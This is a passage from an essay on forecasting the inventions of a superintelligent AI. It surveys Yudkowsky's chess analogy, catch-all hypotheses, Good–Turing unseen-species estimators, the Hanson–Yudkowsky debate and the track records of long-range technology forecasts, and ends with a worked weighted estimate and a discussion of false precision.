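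Yudkowsky describes a stronger version of the claim in an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007). A person would have to play chess as well as Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov in 1997, to predict its next move. By the same reasoning, the future after superhuman intelligence would be absolutely unpredictable. He points out that this conflicts with another popular way of thinking about the future, in which people extend Moore's law to 2099 and so assume that superhuman minds won't change the trend.

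Yudkowsky replies to the strong claim with another example from chess. Deep Blue's programmers couldn't foresee its moves, but they knew it would try to win and had good reason to expect it to beat most people. A spectator can be almost certain of a game's result while being very unsure about each move.

This seems odd, because the moves determine the result. Arbital explains it with an imaginary second program, RandomBlue. Before each move, a human opponent estimates how likely Deep Blue is to make each legal move, and RandomBlue picks one at random with those probabilities. The opponent's predictions for the next move are identical for both programs, but the expected results are very different. If Deep Blue makes a move that seemed unlikely, the move probably has some advantage the opponent missed, whereas the same move by RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

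The If Anyone Builds It page *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* adds that the rules of chess determine which moves are good, but no player can see all their consequences. A stronger player sees more of them, so its surprising moves are evidence about the position. Adler's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a review of the book that the page accompanies, explains the book's distinction between "hard calls" about the path events will take and "easy calls" about where they will end. For example, it is easy to predict that an ice cube will melt in a cup of water, but hard to predict how each molecule will move.

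The chess prediction depends on several things besides the player's strength. The spectator has to know what the player wants, and the rules have to be fixed, so that everyone knows in advance which results are possible and can recognise them. The position also has to be winnable. Stockfish with only a king can't beat an opponent with a king and a queen, however far ahead it searches.

Some inventions meet these conditions. Suppose a company asks an ASI for a catalyst that makes ammonia at room temperature. The goal is clear, a laboratory can check the result, and bacteria already make ammonia this way, so a solution exists. One could reasonably bet on success without being able to name the catalyst. A superconductor that works at room temperature and ordinary pressure is a riskier bet. The goal is just as clear, but nobody knows whether any such material can exist, so the machine, like a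 chess player left with only a king, might be unable to succeed however capable it is.

An invention that nobody has conceived can't be a stated goal, but it could be an unexpected way of reaching one, like a move in the chess comparison. We might therefore be confident that a machine will find a much cheaper way to store energy and still have no idea whether it will use a new effect or a clever combination of old ones. So the reply is much more useful for predicting which problems a machine will solve than for predicting whether its technology will be different in kind.

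A few predictions don't require knowing the goal. Arbital gives the example of finding a huge alien machine with hard metal pipes and superconducting cables. People could guess that the cables carry electricity efficiently without knowing what the electricity is for. Similarly, someone might expect a superintelligence's inventions to waste little energy and to come close to physical limits where those limits matter to it.

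However, Cirkovic and Walker argue that the universe will probably become less predictable as more of it comes under intentional control. Astronomers can calculate where an asteroid will be in a hundred years, but not if a mining company might move it. But a thermostat makes the temperature of a room easier to predict. Control makes the intended results more predictable, at least to people who know the aim, but it can make the things used to achieve them less predictable.

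### Probabilities for theories and inventions without a description

A careful forecaster should give some probability to possibilities that nobody has conceived. The philosopher and physicist Abner Shimony proposed a way to do this in 1970. The forecaster lists every theory that anyone has seriously suggested and adds a "catch-all hypothesis" that all of them are false. The probabilities of the listed theories and the catch-all then add up to 1.

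To update the probabilities on new evidence, the forecaster needs to know how likely that evidence was under each hypothesis, but the catch-all doesn't predict anything in particular. Suppose two theories start at 45% each and the catch-all at 10%, and then an experiment gives a result that had a one-in-a-thousand chance under both theories. If the result was just as unlikely under the catch-all, the catch-all's probability stays at 10%. If the result had a 50% chance under the catch-all, its probability rises to 98%. The forecaster has no principled way to choose between these numbers.

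Wesley Salmon, another philosopher, thought this problem was hopeless, because solving it would require predicting the future history of science. He suggested comparing only the listed theories with one another, since the catch-all doesn't affect the ratio of their probabilities. That is often enough for a scientist choosing between two theories, but it doesn't help someone estimate how likely an unconceived invention is, because the ratio leaves that probability out.

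Kyle Stanford's work suggests that the catch-all often deserves a high probability, at least for fundamental theories. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), he argues that scientists have repeatedly overlooked alternatives that fitted their evidence equally well and that later scientists accepted. For example, Charles Darwin thought that organs shed tiny particles, which collect in the reproductive cells and pass on the parent's traits. Stanford finds no sign that Darwin conceived of the rival idea that parents and children are alike because both develop from the same inherited material. He concludes that today's scientists are probably overlooking alternatives too.

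Ludwig Fahrbach objects that about 80% of all scientific work has taken place since 1950, and that scientists have abandoned few of their most successful theories in that time. Stanford replies that modern science may explore fewer alternatives, because peer review and competition for grants discourage radical ideas. It is hard to tell who is right, because the historical record can't show alternatives that everyone has missed. Even if Stanford is right about overlooked theories, an overlooked theory doesn't always lead to a new technology.

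In 2013 the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule called "reverse Bayesianism" for revising probabilities when someone thinks of a new possibility. In ordinary Bayesian reasoning, when evidence rules out one possibility, its probability passes to the others in proportion to what they already had. Under reverse Bayesianism, when a new possibility is added, the old ones lose probability in proportion to what they had, so the ratios between the old ones stay the same.

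Suppose that in 1985 a physicist gave a 60% chance that the next record-breaking superconductor would contain niobium, as the existing record holder did, and a 40% chance that it would be some other metal. Then a colleague mentions ceramics, and the physicist gives ceramics a 20% chance. Under the rule, niobium falls to 48% and the other metals to 32%, which keeps their ratio at three to two.

The rule is sensible if the new possibility has no bearing on the old ones. But a physicist who had overlooked ceramics might also start to doubt that niobium is special, which would change the ratio. The rule also doesn't determine how much probability ceramics should get. In a later paper, Karni and Vierø let people expect to discover things they can't yet describe, but each person still decides how likely such discoveries are. A forecaster needs data to get a number.

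### Estimating how many effects remain unseen

I. J. Good, who predicted the intelligence explosion, also published the Good–Turing estimate, a method based on an idea of Turing's for estimating how much of a population belongs to kinds nobody has seen yet. The chance that the next item is of a new kind is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of items seen so far.

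The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 200 inventions rest on 70 different physical effects, and 30 of those effects appear in only one invention each. The estimated chance that the next invention rests on an unseen effect is

30 / 200 = 15%

To see why, pick one of the 200 inventions at random and pretend nobody has made it yet. The chance that its effect appears in none of the other 199 is 30 in 200. If the next invention is like the ones before it, its chance of resting on a new effect should be about the same. With so few inventions, luck could easily move the estimate by several percentage points. The estimate also depends on what counts as one effect. If every new superconducting compound counts separately, more effects will appear only once, and the estimate will rise.

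Predicting many inventions ahead is much harder. Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu (2015), in *Estimating the number of unseen species*, explain the problem using the butterflies that the naturalist Alexander Corbet trapped in Malaya over two years in the early 1940s. Corbet caught 118 species once, 74 twice, 44 three times and so on, and he asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species he would find in another two years. Good and a colleague, George Toulmin, later found a simple formula for questions of this kind. If Φ₁ is the number of species caught once, Φ₂ the number caught twice, and the new expedition is *t* times as long as the old one, the expected number of new species is

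*t*Φ₁ − *t*²Φ₂ + *t*³Φ₃ − ...

For another two years, *t* is 1, and Corbet's table gives 75 new species. The formula works well up to that point, but beyond it the powers of *t* grow quickly and dominate the sum. For another four years, *t* is 2, and the same table of 435 species gives 8,388 new ones. Leaving out the table's last column changes that estimate to minus 188,220.

Orlitsky and colleagues stabilize the formula by cutting off the sum at many random points and averaging the results, so that most of the positive and negative errors cancel. They prove that their method stays accurate until the new sample is larger than the old one by a factor proportional to ln *n*, where *n* is the size of the old sample. They also prove that no method can guarantee accuracy much beyond that for every distribution.

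For a sample of *n* = 200 inventions, ln *n* is about 5.3. Ignoring the constant of proportionality, the sample could support a prediction about roughly the next thousand inventions. A millionfold extrapolation would cover the next 200 million, but ln *n* would reach a million only if the sample contained about 10^434,294 inventions.

Anyone who wants to look further ahead has to assume something about the rare kinds. Eriksson (2026), in *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited*, follows earlier statisticians in assuming a power-law tail, in which the number of kinds seen keeps growing as a power of the sample size. If *S* is the number of kinds seen so far, the expected number of new ones is

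*S* × [(1 + *t*)ᵅ − 1]

Eriksson estimates α as the share of known kinds that have appeared only once. In the invented example, this is 30/70, or about 0.43, and a millionfold extrapolation gives about 26,000 new effects. This estimate is very sensitive to the data. If 25 effects had appeared once instead of 30, the estimate would be about 9,700, and with 35 it would be about 70,000.

The power-law assumption matters even more. If nature contained only 100 usable effects, the 200 inventions could look much the same, but at most 30 effects would remain to be found. As with the quality of ideas, what people have found so far is weak evidence about the tail. Even if the power law is right, 200 inventions would support only about a twentyfold extrapolation by Eriksson's rough boundary, again ignoring constants. A millionfold extrapolation would need a first sample of around 200,000.

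New effects may also arrive in groups. Eriksson imagines a group of animals that all live in one cave, so an expedition finds either all of them or none. The expedition couldn't estimate how many are in the cave from the animals it caught elsewhere. Radioactivity was a little like this, since Becquerel's discovery led to nuclear reactors, a treatment for cancer and a way to date rocks.

All these methods assume that new samples come from the same source as the old ones. The estimate of 75 new species applied only if Corbet kept trapping in the same way in the same places. If he had gone back to hunt moths at night with lamps, the estimate would have been useless. A smarter machine would similarly change which kinds of inventions are sampled, whether or not it also produced more of them. If its owners told it to look for unfamiliar effects, far more than 15% of its inventions might rest on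 new effects. If it had learned mainly to imitate existing inventions, the share might be lower.

A mind with vastly more computing power might also find effects that people never would. Suppose people had already discovered every effect within their reach and used each one many times. No effect would have been used only once, so the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next invention uses a new effect would be 0%. That would be right for people, but a machine that could measure or calculate things they can't might find a new effect on its first attempt.

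## Methods for long-range extrapolation and their track records

A forecaster without a reliable sample of past inventions can look for past events of the same general kind, or try to work out what causes a trend and how that cause will change. In a series of blog posts in 2008, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about which method to trust.

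### Past transitions or underlying causes

Hanson judges the new case against a reference class of past cases, the great accelerations in economic growth. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) describes world output since two million BC as three periods of exponential growth, based on hunting, farming and industry. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he writes that output doubled about every 900 years for most of the past seven millennia and now doubles about every 15 years, 60 times as fast. The change from hunting to farming made growth about 250 times as fast.

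If machine intelligence brings another acceleration of similar size, by a factor of 60 to 250, the doubling time would fall from 15 years to between three weeks and three months. Hanson's forecast, quoted in Econlib (2008), was a week to a month, about three times faster than these rounded figures imply.

Hanson also distrusts untested concepts. He argues that people can easily invent a theory of how a mind would improve itself, so they should first show that its concepts explain something familiar for which data exist. *Vet Abstractions* calls this his main criticism of discussions of AI risk. His example of a familiar case is Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. By 1968 Engelbart's team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team was years ahead of everyone else, but it lost most of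 its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concludes that useful tools need thousands of small improvements from many builders and users, as well as a few great insights.

Yudkowsky replies with an argument from economics. Economists had noticed that unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high, which suggested that a government could lower unemployment by allowing higher inflation. But when the US Federal Reserve stopped holding inflation down, employers and workers came to expect inflation and planned for it, and in the 1970s the country had both high inflation and high unemployment. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas drew the general lesson, now called the Lucas critique, that a pattern seen under one policy may not hold under another unless it depends on something the policy doesn't change.

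Moore's law may be a pattern of this kind, because human engineers produced it while thinking at human speed. Yudkowsky imagines engineers who think a million times faster, so that a year of thought takes them 31 seconds. If they still took 18 months to double the speed of their chips, they would have 1.5 million years of thinking time per generation.

He also complains that people who use reference classes choose different ones and have no agreed way to decide between them. The futurist Ray Kurzweil extended Moore's law, Hanson used farming and industry, and an online commenter chose beliefs in the coming of a new world, none of which has come true. In experiments, people predict when they will finish their Christmas shopping more accurately from last year's date than from a detailed plan. But this year's shopping resembles last year's much more than a superintelligence resembles earlier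 inventions such as the plough.

Hanson's approach is most useful as a check on enthusiasm, and Engelbart's failure is evidence that a team with brilliant tools can still stall. But two accelerations are a very small sample. Hanson also expects the next acceleration to change the growth rate "rather than capabilities directly", so his reference class provides little evidence about whether machines would invent new kinds of technology.

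Yudkowsky's approach is strongest at predicting the direction of change, since a trend that engineers produced will probably shift if the engineers become much faster. It is weak at predicting how large the change will be, because he concedes that his model makes only vague predictions, and even very fast engineers would have to wait for someone to build a chip factory. In *The Weak Inside View*, he gives a good argument against his approach: people who simply planned around Moore's law did better than those who thought they knew why progress would be faster or slower. He admits that he has no systematic way to resolve this disagreement.

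### How long-range forecasts have turned out

The accuracy of old forecasts gives some idea of how far to trust new ones. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, of the Hudson Institute, listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by 2000. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight experts rate the list, and about 45 of the 100 proved accurate. Accuracy was about 80% in computers and communication and below about 50% in all other fields. The best forecasts included widespread business use of computers and satellite broadcasts direct to homes. Among the worst were human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

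Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates behind their main list of 100 innovations. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, concludes that they were hugely overconfident. He grants that their statement about the estimates is ambiguous, but they also gave some of their 25 "less likely" innovations odds of up to five to one in favour, or about 83%, so they must have thought those on the main list were even more likely.

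Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, report a better result. They took 81 forecasts for 2020 from five sources, one of them a novel, and ten senior US Army scientists gave them an average accuracy score of 0.76 out of 1. Forecasts about information, such as sensors and electronic warfare, averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, protection and vehicles averaged 0.65.

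The test was fairly generous. A technology counted if any advanced country had a fully tested prototype, and the list contains some opposing forecasts. For example, one source expected combat aircraft to carry high-power lasers and another expected no laser weapons on any ground or air vehicle, so at least one was likely to be right.

Two other evaluations differ mainly in their standards. The programmer Dan Luu checked the predictions of well-known futurists and counted a prediction as wrong if any part of it failed. For example, Kurzweil had predicted that by 2009 people would use computers the size of rings, pins, credit cards and books, and Luu scored this as wrong even though book-sized computers existed. Luu found that 7% of one list of Kurzweil's predictions were right, while a business partner of Kurzweil's had cited the same list as evidence of 86% accuracy.

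In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Karnofsky looked at three science-fiction writers' non-fiction predictions, most of which were for at least 30 years ahead. He left out predictions whose outcome was ambiguous or a near miss.

| Forecaster | Evaluation | Forecasts scored | What counted as correct | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn and Wiener | Albright | 100 | Good average rating from eight experts | about 45% |
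| Five military sources | Kott and Perconti | 81 | Working system somewhere, with partial credit | 76% |
| Arthur C. Clarke | Karnofsky | 277 | Clearly right, unclear cases left out | 47% |
| Isaac Asimov | Karnofsky | 52 | Clearly right, unclear cases left out | 44% |
| Robert Heinlein | Karnofsky | 60 | Clearly right, unclear cases left out | 32% |
| Patrick Dixon | Luu | 79 | Right in every part | 10% |
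| Ray Kurzweil | Luu | 59 | Right in every part | 7% |

If the unclear cases counted as failures, Clarke's rate would fall to 40%, Asimov's to 35% and Heinlein's to 28%. The rates also depend on how hard the predictions were, since anyone can do well by predicting the obvious. Heinlein made 17 hard predictions that had a clear outcome, and one was right.

Luu thinks the better forecasters knew their subjects in depth and studied their own mistakes, but admits to choosing these forecasters from memory because they had done well. In *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, Wise (1976) found that expertise made little difference to the accuracy of American forecasts from that period. Fewer than half of the forecasts had come true or were coming true. The forecasters were better at predicting technologies than at predicting their effects on society.

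In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for a study of varied forecasts over ten years or more that avoided the usual problems, but found none. Many old forecasts are too vague to score. For example, a 1964 forecast of "general immunization" against bacterial and viral diseases by 2000 could mean a universal vaccine or just several common ones. Forecasters rarely said how confident they were, and there is usually no simpler method to compare their forecasts with. It would therefore be a mistake to take 45% or 76% as the chance that a new forecast is right.

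The difference between fields is more informative because two separate evaluations found it. Albright suggests that computing was easier to predict because steady improvements in its capability and cost were already visible in 1967. If so, forecasts of how much compute people will have deserve more trust than forecasts of what they will invent with it.

These success rates don't count the inventions that forecasters failed to mention, so a forecaster could be right about everything on a list and still miss the most important invention of the century. Kott and Perconti say this may be a far more profound limitation than the vagueness of the forecasts.

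### Failures of nerve and imagination

Clarke wrote about the opposite mistake, in which experts declare something impossible and somebody then does it. In *Profiles of the Future* (1962), he describes two ways this happens. In a failure of nerve, the experts have the relevant facts but don't accept what follows from them. In a failure of imagination, the crucial fact is still unknown, and the experts don't allow for it.

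His examples of lost nerve include a calculation that the chemist A. W. Bickerton published in 1926. A gram of matter needs about 15,000 calories to escape the Earth, but a gram of nitroglycerine releases less than 1,500. Bickerton concluded that explosives couldn't send anything to the Moon, since they didn't have enough energy to lift even themselves out of Earth's gravity. But a rocket leaves its burnt fuel behind, so most of the fuel never has to reach escape speed, as Tsiolkovsky's equation had already shown.

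Clarke illustrates the failure of imagination with the philosopher Auguste Comte, who wrote in 1835 that people could never learn what the stars are made of. Nobody could fetch a sample, but in 1859 Gustav Kirchhoff and Robert Bunsen worked out that each element produces its own pattern of lines in a spectrum, and Kirchhoff used these lines to identify sodium in the Sun.

Careful calculation can correct a failure of nerve, as exploratory engineering tries to do, but it can't supply a fact that nobody has discovered. Popper thought future knowledge was unpredictable for much the same reason.

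Clarke's examples are also one-sided, because he chose experts who were wrong. Many other experts have correctly called things impossible, and enthusiasts make mistakes too. In 1949 Clarke expected robot explorers to be "dotted all over Mars" by 1983, but only two working landers had reached it by then.

### A worked estimate

Suppose thinking about research grows a millionfold and the supply of experiments doesn't grow. In the simple models described earlier, output then rises 4 times under a power law with an exponent of 0.1, 10 times under Amdahl's law with a tenth of the work fixed, and 63 times under a power law with an exponent of 0.3.

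Nobody knows which is closest to the truth, so a forecaster has to choose weights. Someone who thinks that experiments are a serious bottleneck, but isn't sure, might choose 40%, 40% and 20%. The mean gain is then

0.4 × 4 + 0.4 × 10 + 0.2 × 63 = 18.2

The median is 10, because the chance of a gain of 4 or less is 40% and the chance of a gain of 10 or less is 80%. The most optimistic model has a fifth of the weight but contributes 12.6 of the mean of 18.2, or 69%. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time. When one weight changes, the remaining weights keep their proportions.

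| Change | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.2 | 10 |
| Weight on the 63-fold gain falls to 10% | 12.6 | 10 |
| Weight on the 63-fold gain rises to 30% | 23.8 | 10 |
| A fifth of the work is fixed, not a tenth | 16.2 | 5 |
| A twentieth of the work is fixed, not a tenth | 22.2 | 20 |
| The higher exponent is 0.4, not 0.3 | 56 | 10 |
| A fourth model, with a 250,000-fold gain, gets 1% | about 2,500 | 10 |

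The fourth model is Kording and Marinescu's formula with an elasticity of 2, which means thinking can easily replace experiments. Giving it a weight of only 1% raises the mean far more than any of the changes to the other models' parameters. So whether thinking can replace experiments matters much more than the exact values of the exponents.

The mean depends mostly on the forecaster's opinion of the least likely model, and the median does not reflect that model at all, so it makes sense to report both along with the full range. None of these figures can show what kind of technology the machine would produce, since ten times as many discoveries could all be recombinations of existing technologies.

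### Rules for judgment

Forecasters should therefore first specify which grade of technology they mean. Satellite broadcasting to homes extended what engineers could already do in 1967, since the first communications satellites were in orbit. Human hibernation needed a biological effect that nobody knew how to produce. A forecaster who treats both simply as "new technology" will be too confident about hibernation or too doubtful about satellite broadcasting.

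It also helps to separate whether something will happen from when, because someone can have good grounds for thinking a technology is possible and no idea of the date. Kott and Perconti cite a 2013 study in which only 14% of forecasts looking more than ten years ahead succeeded. That study counted a forecast as a success only if the event happened close to the predicted year, which for a 20-year forecast meant within six years. Kott and Perconti asked only whether the technology would exist by the deadline, which is probably part of the reason their success rate is so much higher.

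Physics often gives an upper bound on achievable performance, and existing devices or organisms give a lower one. Ho and colleagues estimate a ceiling for conventional chips of about 340 times today's efficiency, so anyone who forecasts a thousandfold improvement must be assuming a different kind of computer and should say so. When the two bounds are close, as with solar cells, there is little room for disagreement about how much the technology can improve.

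The weights should also change with evidence, so a forecaster should be able to name results that would change them. Suppose several laboratories get much better AI but no extra instrument time, and their output of confirmed results rises sharply. If such a rise is three times as likely under the 63-fold model as under either of the other two, Bayes' rule raises that model's weight from 20% to 43%, and the mean gain rises from 18 to 31. If output barely rises, weight should shift towards the lower gains.

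Finally, some decisions make sense under all the models. In the three models of the worked estimate, after the millionfold increase, doubling the amount of thinking again would raise output by 7%, almost nothing and 23%. Running laboratory experiments twice as fast would raise it by about 90%, 100% and 60%. Faster experiments may cost far more than extra compute, so these figures don't determine how to divide a budget. But they give someone planning for very capable machines a good reason to work on speeding up laboratories and clinical trials without first deciding which model is right.

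### False precision

All this arithmetic may make guesses seem more reliable than they are. Luu raises this objection to a model that Karnofsky used to forecast when AI would transform the world. In the model, the probability of this happening by 2100 is 34% if computers stop improving and 88% if computing power becomes free and unlimited. The forecast therefore depends heavily on how much cheaper computing will get, and Luu writes that someone without deep expertise in hardware guessed that number. Luu would trust the model's output less than a plain guess, whose uncertainty is at least obvious.

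The objection holds for the worked estimate if anyone treats its result, 18.2, as a measurement. The weights of 40%, 40% and 20% are guesses, and the calculation doesn't improve them. But someone who says that a large gain is "likely" has also guessed at weights, and nobody else can see them or work out which one matters most. Muehlhauser adds that forecasters who are right half the time have done well if they claimed 50% confidence and badly if they claimed 90%, so without numbers nobody can tell how good they are.

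Vague words can also mislead the people who act on them. In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy that the plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs had a "fair chance" of success. The officer who wrote the phrase later said he had meant odds of three to one against. A figure of 25% would also have been a guess, but Kennedy would have known how likely the officer thought success was.
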